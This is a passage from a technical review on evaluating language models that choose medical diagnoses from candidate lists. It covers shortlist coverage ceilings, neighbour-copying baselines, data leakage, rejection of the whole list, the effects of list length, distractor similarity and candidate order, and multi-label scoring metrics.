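*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) reports a far worse shortlist, though for EU legal texts rather than medicine. A search chose the 32 of 100 subject labels closest to each document, and these included only 31.2% of the correct ones. Choosing 32 labels at random would have included 32% on average, so the search did no better than chance.

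Kumar derives the resulting cap on the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and label recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Let $\rho$ be the share of correct labels that reach the shortlist. The best possible model selects all of these and nothing else, so $P = 1$ and $R = \rho$, and

$$F_1 \le \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.312$, no model that used this shortlist could score above 0.476, however well it understood the documents. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could easily have blamed the models for a limit set by the shortlist.

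### Past cases as reading matter or as a closed list

A direct test of the closed list would retrieve the same past cases for each patient in two conditions. In one, the model would read the cases and write a free answer, and in the other it would choose from a list of their diagnoses. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the list format. No published study appears to have made this comparison for medical diagnosis, and the closest experiments each change something else.

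Lee, Zhang and colleagues show that similar past cases can make a model much more accurate even when it writes its own answer without a list of candidates. Their benchmark, OGCaReBench, has 639 questions about unusual patients, which the model answers in free text with a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly unaided and up to 82% after reading the five most similar reports from a library of 53,617.

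A closed list might have prevented some of the remaining errors. Four leading general-purpose models still made many mistakes even when the researchers gave them the report that contained the answer. More than 40% of these mistakes came from doing a different task from the one in the question. For instance, a model might combine several treatments or add later steps, which it could not do if it had to pick one treatment from a list.

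Reading labelled cases may also have much the same effect as seeing a list of candidates. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort political texts into categories after reading similar texts that people had labelled. They then changed some of the labels without changing the retrieved texts or the written definitions. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.43, so the model was evidently basing much of its answer on the labels attached to the retrieved texts.

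In roughly the reverse approach, Zhang and colleagues kept the candidate list and varied the information that came with it. The table gives precision among the top ten predictions for diagnoses new to the patient and for all diagnoses.

| What Qwen3-8B received | New diagnoses | All diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's record | 2.8 | 47.0 |
| The record and the candidate list | 12.1 | 50.8 |
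| The same, with past diagnoses in order of importance | 14.3 | 52.6 |
| The same, with links from past diagnoses to candidates | 24.4 | 51.7 |
| No language model: the list-maker's own ranking | 16.5 | 45.4 |

The list alone more than quadrupled the language model's score on new diagnoses. Some of that gain may be trivial, because the list left out everything the patient had already had, and repeating an old diagnosis is always wrong in this test. With only the list, the model also did worse than the program that had made the list. It did better than that program only when it was also given which of the patient's past diagnoses most often occurred with each candidate in other people, so the list alone lacked useful information for predicting new diagnoses.

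In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval in mathematics tutoring across five models of different strength. They asked each model which of 55 known misconceptions explained a pupil's error, using 220 examples. In the last condition below, the model wrote a guess, a search found the misconceptions closest to it, and the model ranked those.

| Model | No help | Five fixed examples | Retrieved text | Retrieved shortlist |
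|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 27.3% | 23.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.9% | 29.1% | 35.5% | 37.7% |
| Phi-4 | 43.6% | 44.1% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |

The shortlist helped the weakest model most and slightly hurt the strongest. But five fixed examples gave Mistral nearly all of the same gain, so the improvement probably came more from showing what an answer should look like than from retrieval. Qwen3.5's loss was six questions out of 220, which could be chance.

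The coverage formula gives a reason to expect such a pattern. All five models already had the full list of 55, where coverage is 100%. If a shortlist covered 90% of the answers, Qwen3.5 would need a selection accuracy of about 61% to match its unaided accuracy of 54.5%, while Mistral would need less than 9% to match its own. The shortlist also beat the retrieved text for every model, by between 2 and 10 points. This result comes closest to comparing a list with context, but the shortlist condition also let the model write a guess first.

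### Copying the neighbours

If half the retrieved patients had Graves' disease, a program could copy the most common diagnosis and be right without any language model. A fair test has to report how often such a program is right when given the same retrieved patients, because only the improvement over it is evidence of the model's skill.

Mishra and colleagues ran this baseline. Giving Mistral-7B similar labelled examples raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77 on the reports of violence, and from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos. Copying the most common label among the same examples produced 93% of the first gain and 75% of the second. Across two models and three datasets, the language model did better than copying in five of six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.056. Its advantage was largest when the leading labels had similar support among the examples, and it had no advantage when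 all the examples had the same label.

The results may not carry over to medicine, where a patient's record holds much more evidence than a sentence from a manifesto. But they suggest looking for the model's contribution among patients whose neighbours have different diagnoses. For example, if the thyroid patient's neighbours were split evenly between Graves' disease and subacute thyroiditis, her painless gland and bulging eyes should decide the diagnosis. An evaluator could report accuracy separately for patients whose neighbours agree and those whose neighbours disagree.

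When the task is to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit, the equivalent baseline copies the diagnoses from the last visit. In *Risk Horizons*, this baseline placed 19.0% of the true diagnoses in the top ten, and the program that generates the candidate list placed only slightly more, 19.5%. Llama 3.3 70B raised the figure to 30.6% by reordering the candidates, so the language model clearly contributed some of the accuracy here.

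### Duplicates and leaks

Hospital datasets often include several visits by the same patient. The main dataset in *Risk Horizons* has 97,943 visits by 34,775 people, an average of almost three each. If an evaluator splits the visits at random between the library and the test, the closest match to a visit may be the same patient's visit from a few months earlier, with the same chronic diseases and perhaps the same paragraphs in the notes. The test would then overstate how well the search finds other, similar patients. To prevent this, *Risk Horizons* puts all of a patient's visits on one side of the split and uses only the library side to work out which events go together. Zhang and colleagues also split by patient.

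Even when patients are split between the library and the test, the same text can appear in both. Mishra and colleagues removed library texts that also appeared in the test, 48 from the reports of violence and 17 from the manifestos. They also tried stricter filters, including one that barred examples from the same manifesto as the test text. The medical equivalents would be two reports of one patient or two notes with the same copied passage.

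In OGCaReBench, the library contains the source report for every question by design. Lee, Zhang and colleagues had a language model alter the questions, for example by changing the patient's age, replacing medical terms with equivalents and adding unrelated illnesses, so that a search cannot simply match the wording. Because the library still holds a report with the right answer, the 82% applies to patients with a very close published precedent. To estimate the benefit for other patients, an evaluator could delete each question's source report and run the test again.

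The DeepLens result carries a similar risk, because the system searches more than 200 million scholarly records and could find the journal article that a *DiagnosisArena* case came from. Bayeshi and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the model to leave disease names out of its notes on the literature, but a distinctive finding in those notes could still point to the answer. Excluding the source articles from the search would be safer.

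### Letting the model reject the list

If the candidate lists contain the correct disease for 70% of patients, the model will misdiagnose the other 30% unless it can reject every candidate. A fair test should include such patients and let the model answer that no candidate fits.

The model in *Risk Horizons* cannot reject all the candidates. In *KREL*, the model may decide that none of the candidates for a given finding is right, and Bayeshi and colleagues require the system to report insufficient evidence when no candidate is adequate. A model given this option may still not use it well, since many models chose a wrong answer when examiners removed the right one.

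Ordinary accuracy does not count a justified rejection as correct. The system with ten candidates diagnoses 56 of 100 patients correctly and 44 wrongly. Suppose it could reject the list, and did so for 21 of the 30 patients whose correct diagnosis is not on it, but also for 5 of the 56 it would have diagnosed correctly.

| | Must choose | May reject the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 56 | 51 |
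| Wrong diagnoses | 44 | 23 |
| Lists rejected | 0 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 56% to 51%, but wrong diagnoses nearly halve. Most doctors would presumably prefer the system with fewer wrong diagnoses, so evaluators should report wrong diagnoses and rejections separately.

A system can also try to answer the question itself after rejecting the list. If it then gets a share $w$ of the uncovered patients right, and rejects the list only for them, the formula becomes

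$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times w.$$

With $w = 0.2$, the ten-candidate system would gain six points and reach 62%. The full gain requires perfect rejections, which no model has shown.

### How rare diseases drop off the list

A search can suggest a disease only if someone in the library had it. If patients arrive at random, a library of 34,775 patients, the number in *Risk Horizons*, has about an even chance of containing no case of a disease that affects one patient in 50,000. Changing K or improving the language model cannot make up for a missing case. In the *Risk Horizons* dataset, about 8% of the distinct medical codes in the test records never appeared in the training records.

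A single past case is often not enough either. It must rank above thousands of similar-looking cases of common diseases, and two people with the same rare disease may have different symptoms. Lee, Zhang and colleagues tried 15 search methods on their unusual cases, and most ranked the right report first less than half the time, even though it was always in the library. The right report was almost always in the first 100 to 1,000 results, but that is far too many for a model to read. Copying the most common diagnosis does even worse, because a single rare case is outnumbered when the other nine are common.

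The search also misses many diagnoses that are new to a patient, whether or not the disease is rare. Without a language model, the program in *Risk Horizons* found 64.6% of the diagnoses that a patient had received on an earlier visit and 8.4% of the new ones, which made up 72% of the total. Some of the new diagnoses followed accidents that nothing in the record could have predicted, so a better search would not find them all.

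An average over patients can hide these failures. Suppose that 99% of patients have common diseases with 95% coverage, and the other 1% have rare diseases that the search never lists. Overall coverage is 94%, yet every patient with a rare disease gets a list without the right answer. Averaging over diseases instead reveals the problem, and Kumar derives a ceiling for that average too. Each disease's contribution is capped at $2\rho_i/(1+\rho_i)$, where $\rho_i$ is how often the search lists disease $i$ when it is the correct answer. A disease that is never listed therefore contributes zero, however few patients have it.

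The model's own memory may not be a reliable fallback, because Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts are also the hardest for models to recall. Searching a catalogue that describes each disease by its symptoms doesn't require a similar past patient, but Chen's search of this kind still missed the correct disease for 30% of patients.

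## How the number and similarity of candidates change accuracy

A model choosing among four diagnoses has only three possible wrong answers, while a model answering freely has thousands. This difference alone may explain why models are less accurate on open-ended questions, with accuracy falling as the number of possible answers grows. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same cases with increasingly long lists of candidate diagnoses.

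### If only the length of the list mattered

The simplest version of this idea treats the candidates as rivals for the model's choice. The correct answer has a weight $w$, every distractor has a weight of 1, and the chance of choosing a candidate is its share of the total weight. Accuracy with $K$ candidates is then

$$A(K) = \frac{w}{w + K - 1}.$$

With $w = 27$, the model is 27 times as likely to pick Graves' disease as to pick any particular distractor.

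| Candidates | 4 | 10 | 20 | 148 | 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with $w = 27$ | 90% | 75% | 58.7% | 15.5% | 0.2% |

The weight $w$ represents what the model knows about the case and is the same in every column, so a fall from 90% to 15.5% doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows less than its exam score suggested. In this formula, every extra candidate reduces the correct answer's share, unlike in the earlier guessing formula, where a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

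The formula also predicts that each of the first few distractors lowers accuracy more for weaker models. With $w = 2$, a second distractor lowers accuracy by 17 points and a third by 10, whereas with $w = 27$ each lowers it by about 3. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *CLEAR*, which tested 17 models on medical questions with one, two and three distractors. On MedQA, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy fell 14 points with the second distractor and 7 with the third, while the largest model's fell 7 and 4 points.

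The formula assumes that all distractors are equally likely to be chosen and that adding a candidate doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. Experiments with longer lists contradict both assumptions.

### How much searching a list saves

A candidate list also saves the model some searching. Information theory measures the saving in bits, and one bit corresponds to one of the yes-or-no questions counted earlier. Finding one of $N$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and finding one of $K$ candidates takes $\log_2 K$, so a list that contains the correct answer saves

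$$\log_2 N - \log_2 K = \log_2 \frac{N}{K}.$$

If $N$ is the number of ICD-10 classes, about 14,000, then a list of four options reduces the information needed to identify the answer by 11.8 bits, a list of ten by 10.5 bits and a list of 148 by 6.6 bits. Each doubling of the list's length makes this reduction one bit smaller.

Like the earlier count of questions, these figures overstate how much a list of candidates helps, because the patient's record has already ruled out most of the answers the list excludes. Leaving subacute thyroiditis off the thyroid patient's list helps much more than leaving off a broken wrist, which was never a plausible answer. The formula gives the same number of bits saved for two lists of the same length, even though one may be much harder than the other.

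### Random distractors and near neighbours

Hou and Hu separated the effects of number and similarity using their traditional Chinese medicine records. They tested five models on 915 cases, each with four candidate lists: the correct syndrome with nine random others, with its nine nearest neighbours, with its 19 nearest neighbours, and with all 147 other syndromes. To find the neighbours, they summarised the wording of the training records for each syndrome and ranked the other syndromes by how closely their summaries matched. The nearest neighbours are therefore syndromes whose records are worded similarly, which may not be the ones a doctor would most easily confuse with the correct answer.

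The table also includes a much smaller reference model, ZY-BERT, which Hou and Hu trained on records from the same collection.

| | 10 random | 10 near neighbours | 20 near neighbours | All 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 65.9% | 34.9% | 29.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 65.5% | 34.4% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 65.4% | 32.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
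| Mimo-v2.5-pro | 63.2% | 32.1% | 25.6% | 14.8% |
| Mean of the five | 65.3% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 19.2% |
| Trained reference | 87.8% | – | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Blind guessing | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.7% |

Replacing random distractors with near neighbours in a list of the same length lowered the five models' accuracy by 31 points on average. Lengthening the list of near neighbours from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 6 more points, and lengthening it to 148 lowered it by another 9. Each model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the 31-point drop is far too large to be chance. It was also almost the same size in all five models (30 to 33 points).

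Some of the 6-point loss occurs because a blind guess is less likely to be right when there are more candidates. After correcting for blind guessing, the scores are 26.6% with 10 near neighbours and 24.0% with 20, a difference of 2.6 points. The same correction leaves a 35-point difference between random distractors and near neighbours.

The make-up of the list affected accuracy more than most of the patient's record did. In a separate run with 20 near neighbours, the models' average accuracy rose by about 8 points, from 19.2% when they saw only the patient's main complaint to 27.3% when they also saw the history and examination findings.

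Many of the errors were near misses. With 20 near neighbours, the models ranked the correct syndrome second or third in 23–29% of cases. Even when they could defer the decision or ask for more evidence, they committed to a diagnosis in 84–97% of these cases, and to a wrong diagnosis in 62–74% of all cases.

Two features of the design limit how well the results apply to clinical practice. Hou and Hu capped the number of cases per syndrome, so rare syndromes affect the accuracy figures more than they would in a clinic. They also built each near-neighbour list around the correct answer, so a model could in principle find the answer by choosing the candidate that most resembles the others, though the low scores suggest that the models didn't do this.

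A list of diagnoses from similar past patients is probably closer in difficulty to the near-neighbour lists than to the random one, because the search selects patients who resemble the new case. A model tested with random distractors will therefore probably score much lower when it is given retrieved candidates.

### Counting the rivals that matter

The choice model fails badly on the full list. To reproduce the 27.8% average with 20 near neighbours, it needs

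$$w = \frac{19 \times 0.278}{0.722} \approx 7.3.$$

With 148 candidates it then predicts $7.3/(7.3+147)$, or about 5%, but the five models averaged 19%.

The obvious fix is to let distractors have different weights. If $R$ is the total weight of the distractors, measured in average near neighbours, accuracy is $w/(w+R)$. An accuracy of 19.2% with $w = 7.3$ requires $R \approx 31$, so the 147 wrong answers in the full list together weigh as much as about 31 average near neighbours. The first 19 distractors account for 19 of that, so the other 128 syndromes add only about 12, or less than a tenth of a near neighbour each.

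The effect is even clearer for the trained reference model. Its accuracy with 20 near neighbours gives $w \approx 30$, from which the formula predicts 17% accuracy on the full list, but the model scored 58.8%. Its effective number of rivals rises only from 19 to 21, so the 128 extra syndromes together compete about as strongly as two near neighbours. The model scores all 148 syndromes, and the software then ignores those that aren't on the list. A longer list therefore doesn't change the scores, and it lowers accuracy only when an added syndrome scores higher than the correct one.

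Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 148 reduced the number of correct answers by 31% for the language models, compared with 4% for the reference model. Part of that difference may come from the language models' difficulty processing a long list, and part from their weaker knowledge of these syndromes, which would make more of the 128 added candidates seem plausible.

The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how many rival answers a model faces when it has no list of options. The twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 82.3% with options, which gives $w \approx 14$ if every question has four. Their open-ended score of 50.9% then corresponds to about 13 or 14 effective rivals, each as tempting as one of the examiner's distractors. The four options nominally save nearly 12 bits of search, but they had about the same effect as cutting a list of 14 or 15 plausible answers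 to four, which saves less than 2 bits. This estimate treats writing an answer as choosing from an unseen list and ignores recall failures and marking errors, so the true number of rivals may be even lower.

### Easy cases, hard cases and average accuracy

Unequal distractors are not the only possible reason for the slow fall. Cases differ too. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, worked out how accuracy changes with the number of labels for any program that scores each label separately and picks the highest. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, give the result in its simplest form. For each case, let $C$ be the probability that the correct label outscores one wrong label drawn at random. With $K$ candidates, the correct label must outscore $K-1$ of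 them, so

$$\text{expected accuracy at } K = \text{the average of } C^{K-1} \text{ over all cases}.$$

This extends the earlier calculation, in which a model that ranked the correct diagnosis above a share $\kappa$ of the wrong ones beat three random distractors with probability $\kappa^3$, by averaging over cases. Suppose $C$ is 1 for half the cases and 0.9 for the other half. Accuracy is 86% with 4 candidates, 69% with 10 and 50% with 148, because the model gets the easy half right however long the list is. If every case had the same $C$ and accuracy with 4 candidates were again 86%, it would be about 65% with 10 candidates and 0.1% with 148. An evaluator who extrapolates from an average as though all cases were alike will therefore predict far too steep a fall.

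A mixture of this kind fits part of Hou and Hu's results well. Suppose the five models always choose the correct answer in 17.7% of cases, however long the list, and have $w = 2.65$ in the rest, with all distractors equally likely to be chosen. The choice model then matches their scores with 20 and 148 candidates. It predicts 36% with 10 near neighbours, close to the 34% they averaged, but also 36% with 10 random distractors, where they averaged 65%. Differences between cases could therefore explain why accuracy falls slowly as the list grows, but only differences between distractors can explain the 31-point gap between lists of the same length.

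A random list is easy because it usually leaves out the few labels the model ranks above the correct one. A model that ranks the correct syndrome eleventh out of 148 would always fail on the full list. With nine random distractors, it would succeed 52% of the time, the chance that none of the ten higher-ranked syndromes is on the list. A score with random distractors mostly shows that the correct answer is near the top of the model's ranking.

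The theorem requires each label's score to stay the same regardless of which other labels are on the list. The trained reference model meets that condition. A language model processes the whole list before it answers, so adding other candidates may change which of two candidates it ranks higher.

### Lists of up to 640 candidates

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) varied the number of candidates from 5 to 160 on tasks that included choosing a diagnosis from hospital records, finding the passage that answers a question, and assigning scientific papers to a category. Most of the tests used 200 cases. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, on every task and for every family of models, though by very different amounts. When they repeated the passage-finding test with 1,000 cases, Phi-4-mini fell from 88.0% with 5 candidates to 28.7% with 160, Llama 3.1 8B from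 95.3% to 62.2%, and Qwen3-30B from 99.3% to 91.2%.

An extended version of the diagnosis task used up to 640 candidates and added GPT-5.4 to the models tested. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 98.5% of cases with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three smaller models scored about 9%, 2% and 0% with 640 candidates.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues tracked the probability a model assigns to each candidate's number in the list. The correct answer's probability fell sharply as the list grew, which they interpret as the model losing confidence in it. But a fall like this would happen anyway, because more candidates must share a total probability of one. In the choice model, the correct answer's probability drops from 90% to 15.5% even though its weight stays the same.

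The ratio of the correct answer's probability to the strongest distractor's is more informative. In the choice model, this ratio stays constant as long as the strongest distractor is the same, but here it fell. For one of the models, the correct answer's probability fell from 0.88 with 5 candidates to 0.44 with 160, while the strongest distractor's rose from 0.11 to 0.22, so the ratio dropped from eight to two. Some of this drop would occur even if the model judged each candidate exactly as before, because a longer list is more likely to include a strong distractor.

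#### Prompt length

Adding candidates also lengthens the prompt, and models often reason less well over long texts. With 160 candidates, the diagnosis prompts averaged over 18,000 tokens. To test the effect of length alone, Lin and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Accuracy barely fell on the passage-finding task, and Phi-4-mini even improved. On the diagnosis task, the average losses across the added lengths were 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B, 3.6 for Phi-4-mini and 6.5 for Llama, which are small compared with the effect of adding candidates. However, the filler was one short paragraph repeated many times, which is easier to ignore than 155 plausible diagnoses, and it added less than half the length of the longest prompts. In a second test of length, making the distractors wordier without adding more of them also did not consistently lower accuracy.

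Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, ran a similar control outside medicine and found that the effect of length depends on the model. The task was to find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced sentence among up to 100 Korean sentences. Adding padding changed the accuracy of two Gemini models and A.X-4.0 only modestly. But HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy with 100 easy candidates varied by 47 points between types of padding, and was lowest with English text. Length therefore accounts for a large part of the drop in some models, but can't explain it in general.

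#### The pull of early options

As the lists grew longer, models chose more often from the top. In the diagnosis task with 160 candidates, Llama picked an answer from the first fifth of the list in 81% of cases, Phi-4-mini in 69% and Qwen3-30B in 46%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. The bias remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so it comes from the order of the candidates rather than their numbers.

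Lin and colleagues then kept the distractors fixed and moved only the correct answer. The later it appeared, the less often the model chose it, and the effect grew with the length of the list. This is the best evidence that long lists themselves cause errors, because the case and the distractors stayed the same. The result also violates the condition behind Slavutsky and Benjamini's formula, since a candidate's score depends on its position in the list.

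Lee and Son found the same tendency to pick early candidates in two of their five models. With 100 candidates from the harder pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked 71% of its answers from the first 20 and 2% from the last 20. For EXAONE-4.0, the figures were 64% and 1%. The Gemini models showed almost no such tendency, even on the questions they got wrong.

A model's bias towards early candidates is harder to detect when a retrieval system supplies the list, because the system normally puts the most similar patient first. The model would look accurate whenever the search ranked the correct diagnosis near the top, but would rarely choose a correct diagnosis from the bottom. Shuffling the retrieved candidates would show how much of the model's accuracy depends on their order.

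### Splitting and shuffling long lists

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model chooses from small groups of candidates, and the winners go on to further rounds until one remains. In the second, the model sees the whole list in several different orders, then makes a final choice among the candidates it picked. They report that each method raises accuracy by roughly 20 points with 160 candidates, on diagnoses as well as passages.

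Their detailed figures, for Llama 3.1 8B on the passage-finding task, are less uniform.

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from all 160 | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Rounds of small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 seconds |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 seconds |

The gains here are 13.5 and 19 points. The 19-point gain is doubtful because a repeat of the shuffling method with five random seeds averaged 54.4% on the same task, model and list length. That average is inconsistent with the 76.5% behind the 19-point gain, and it is lower than the accuracy of a single choice, which shuffling should improve.

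Splitting a long list into small groups, with the winners advancing to the next round, can also show whether the list's length causes errors. If a model had a fixed ranking of the candidates, splitting the list would not change its final answer, because its top-ranked candidate would win every round. Any real gain in accuracy must therefore come from avoiding errors that the long list causes. However, a correct answer that loses in the first round is eliminated, and the chance of losing it grows with the number of candidates.

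A genetics study independently supports splitting the candidates into smaller groups. When doctors sequence a patient's genes to explain a rare disease, they often find dozens of suspicious variants and must decide which gene is responsible. In *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank lists of 5, 25 and 50 genes for patients whose responsible gene was known. The models ranked that gene lower the later it appeared in the prompt, and they favoured well-studied genes. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 judge random groups of five and averaged each gene's score over many groupings. This raised accuracy in all three patient collections, with the largest gains on the longer lists.

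### Lists whose length matters less

Accuracy doesn't always fall as the number of candidates grows. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared 5 options with 11 on 300 school mathematics problems, using models from 2024. The last option was always "Something else". When the correct answer was always among the other options, GPT-4o scored 91.3% with 5 options and 91.7% with 11. The two Llama models also showed no significant change, but Gemma 7B fell from 67.3% to 45.7%.

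With 11 options, the choice model predicts 81% accuracy for GPT-4o, which is clearly wrong, and 45% for Gemma, which is almost exactly right. GPT-4o can calculate the number and look for it in the list, so extra options make no difference. Gemma seems to have relied much more on the options. On a second set of 300 problems, which required deductions from several stated facts, all five models' accuracy differed significantly between the two list lengths and was usually higher with the shorter list. A model can rarely calculate a diagnosis before looking at the options, so the mathematics results probably understate the effect of list length in medicine.

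Gene ranking is a closer parallel. In *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a patient's signs and symptoms and a list of genes to rank. The list contained the responsible gene and between 4 and 99 others chosen at random from all human genes. The table gives the share of cases in which the responsible gene ranked first. Exomiser is an established program that scores each gene against databases of known diseases.

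| Genes in the list | GPT-4, 500 Saudi cases | GPT-4, 100 ClinVar cases | Exomiser, same ClinVar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.0% | 93% | 89% |
| 25 | 75.4% | 82% | 84% |
| 50 | 66.4% | 81% | 84% |
| 75 | 59.8% | 71% | 82% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 68% | 82% |

GPT-4's accuracy on the Saudi cases fell by 37 points, but the choice model, fitted to the five-gene lists, predicts a larger fall, to 35% with 100 genes. A random gene usually has little to do with the patient's symptoms, so most of the 99 incorrect genes were weak candidates. On the ClinVar cases, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 25 points and Exomiser's by only 7. That comparison favours Exomiser, because the symptoms for these cases came from the same database that it searches. Even so, its small drop suggests that a system with a stable score for each gene can handle many irrelevant genes. With the prompt wording used here, GPT-4 also left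 at least one listed gene out of its ranking in about 14% of the Saudi prompts, an error that Exomiser doesn't make.

Longer lists can even help when a good search supplies the candidates. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a conventional program to rank each patient's genes, then gave a language model the top 10 to 500 with descriptions of the diseases linked to each gene. The responsible gene was in the final top ten for 92.8% of patients with 10 candidates, about 94.4% with 50, and about 94.9% with 100 or 500. Every gene on a 10-gene list is automatically in the top ten, so 92.8% is that list's coverage, the share of patients whose responsible gene was on it. The longer lists raised coverage by about two percentage points, and the model preserved almost all of that gain.

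Ranking the correct gene in the top ten is easier than ranking it first, and the gains in first place were weaker and less stable. But these lists differ from random ones in ways that matter for retrieval. The conventional program had already put the most plausible genes first, so each extension added less plausible ones, and the model had written evidence about every candidate. The researchers settled on 100 genes and combined ten runs by voting, which reduced the noise that longer lists bring.

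The table compares several of these results with the choice model's predictions from the shortest list.

| Model and task | Shortest list | Longer list | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 91.3% of 5 | 11 | 81% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B, mathematics | 67.3% of 5 | 11 | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Korean, hard pool | 98.8% of 4 | 100 | 72% | 86% |
| EXAONE-4.0, Korean, hard pool | 81.2% of 4 | 100 | 12% | 14% |
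| EXAONE-4.0, Korean, easy pool | 99.8% of 4 | 100 | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-4, genes, Saudi cases | 93.0% of 5 | 100 | 35% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding passages | 95.3% of 5 | 160 | 34% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% of 5 | 640 | 29% | 49% |

Most models scored above the prediction, as expected if some distractors are weak or some cases are easy. The exception was EXAONE with easy distractors, which was almost perfect with 4 candidates and should have stayed near 95% but fell 28 points. Weak distractors and easy cases can't cause a larger drop than the formula predicts, so the long list must have made the model worse at choosing between candidates. The predictions are rough when the starting score is close to 100%. For example, GPT-5.4's 98.5% means three errors in 200 cases, and one error more or fewer would move its prediction by several points.

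List length can also affect accuracy, regardless of how hard the distractors are, when it differs from the length a model was trained on. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), models were trained with rewards for choosing correctly on questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options. They did best when the test had the same number of options as their training. Accuracy fell as the two numbers grew further apart, and too few options in training usually did more harm than too many. A model trained on thousands of four-option exam questions may therefore do worse with 50 retrieved diagnoses partly because it has never practised on lists that long.

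### What to report with a score

An accuracy figure from a candidate list means little without $K$, because a longer list lowers both the odds of a lucky guess and, as the choice model shows, the score of a model whose knowledge hasn't changed. Lee and Son therefore report a chance-corrected accuracy,

$$\frac{A - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect score. This makes different lengths easier to compare, but it corrects only for guessing. It can't correct for similar distractors, as the 35-point difference between Hou and Hu's two lists of ten shows.

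The evaluator should therefore also state how the distractors were chosen: at random, by resemblance to the correct answer, from other models' mistakes, or by a search for similar patients. Where possible, the evaluator should test the same cases with both random and near-neighbour distractors, using candidate lists of the same length.

Testing the same cases with several list lengths, for example 4, 10, 20 and the full catalogue, shows how quickly accuracy falls, which a single length can't. It also lets readers estimate the effective number of rivals at each length. Each longer list should keep all the candidates from the shorter ones, so that candidates are only added and never replaced. For retrieved lists, the comparison should again cover only patients whose correct diagnosis appears on every list.

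If the model can reject the whole list, the number of candidates also affects how often it does so correctly. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" in difficult published cases and added distractors one at a time. GPT-5.2's rate of correct rejection fell three to four times as fast as its ordinary accuracy had, and with three distractors it rejected the list in only about half the cases. A rejection rate measured on short exam questions therefore probably overstates how often the model would correctly reject a list of 50.

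The order of the candidates should vary as well. Lee and Son drew new distractors and reshuffled the list 1,000 times for each of their 30 target sentences, which removed nearly all the chance variation from the choice and order of candidates. Scores still differed much more between sentences than between shuffles. Repeated shuffling gives a precise score for the cases in the test, but finding out whether that score holds for other patients requires more cases.

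## When several candidates are correct: choosing too many or too few

Most of the tests so far had one correct answer per question, but patients often have several diagnoses at once. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that more than half of people aged 65 and over have at least two conditions. A model then has to judge each candidate and also decide how many to select. With ten candidates, it can give ten different replies if it must select exactly one, and 1,023 if it may select one or more. A model that ranks every correct diagnosis above every wrong one can still fail by selecting too few or too many.

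### One patient, six scores

Suppose the thyroid patient has both Graves' disease and atrial fibrillation, and the model sees ten candidates that include both. Evaluators commonly score its selection in six ways:

- Exact match is 1 if the model selects both correct diagnoses and nothing else, and 0 otherwise.
- Precision is the share of the selected diagnoses that are correct.
- Label recall is the share of the correct diagnoses that the model selected.
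- F1 combines these two. If $t$ is the number of correct diagnoses selected, $f$ the number of wrong ones selected and $u$ the number of correct ones missed, then $F_1 = 2t/(2t+f+u)$.
- Jaccard overlap is $t/(t+f+u)$, the number of diagnoses in both the selection and the answer key divided by the number in either.
- "Any hit" is 1 if at least one selected diagnosis is correct.

| Selection | Exact match | Precision | Label recall | F1 | Jaccard | Any hit |
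|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct, nothing else | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
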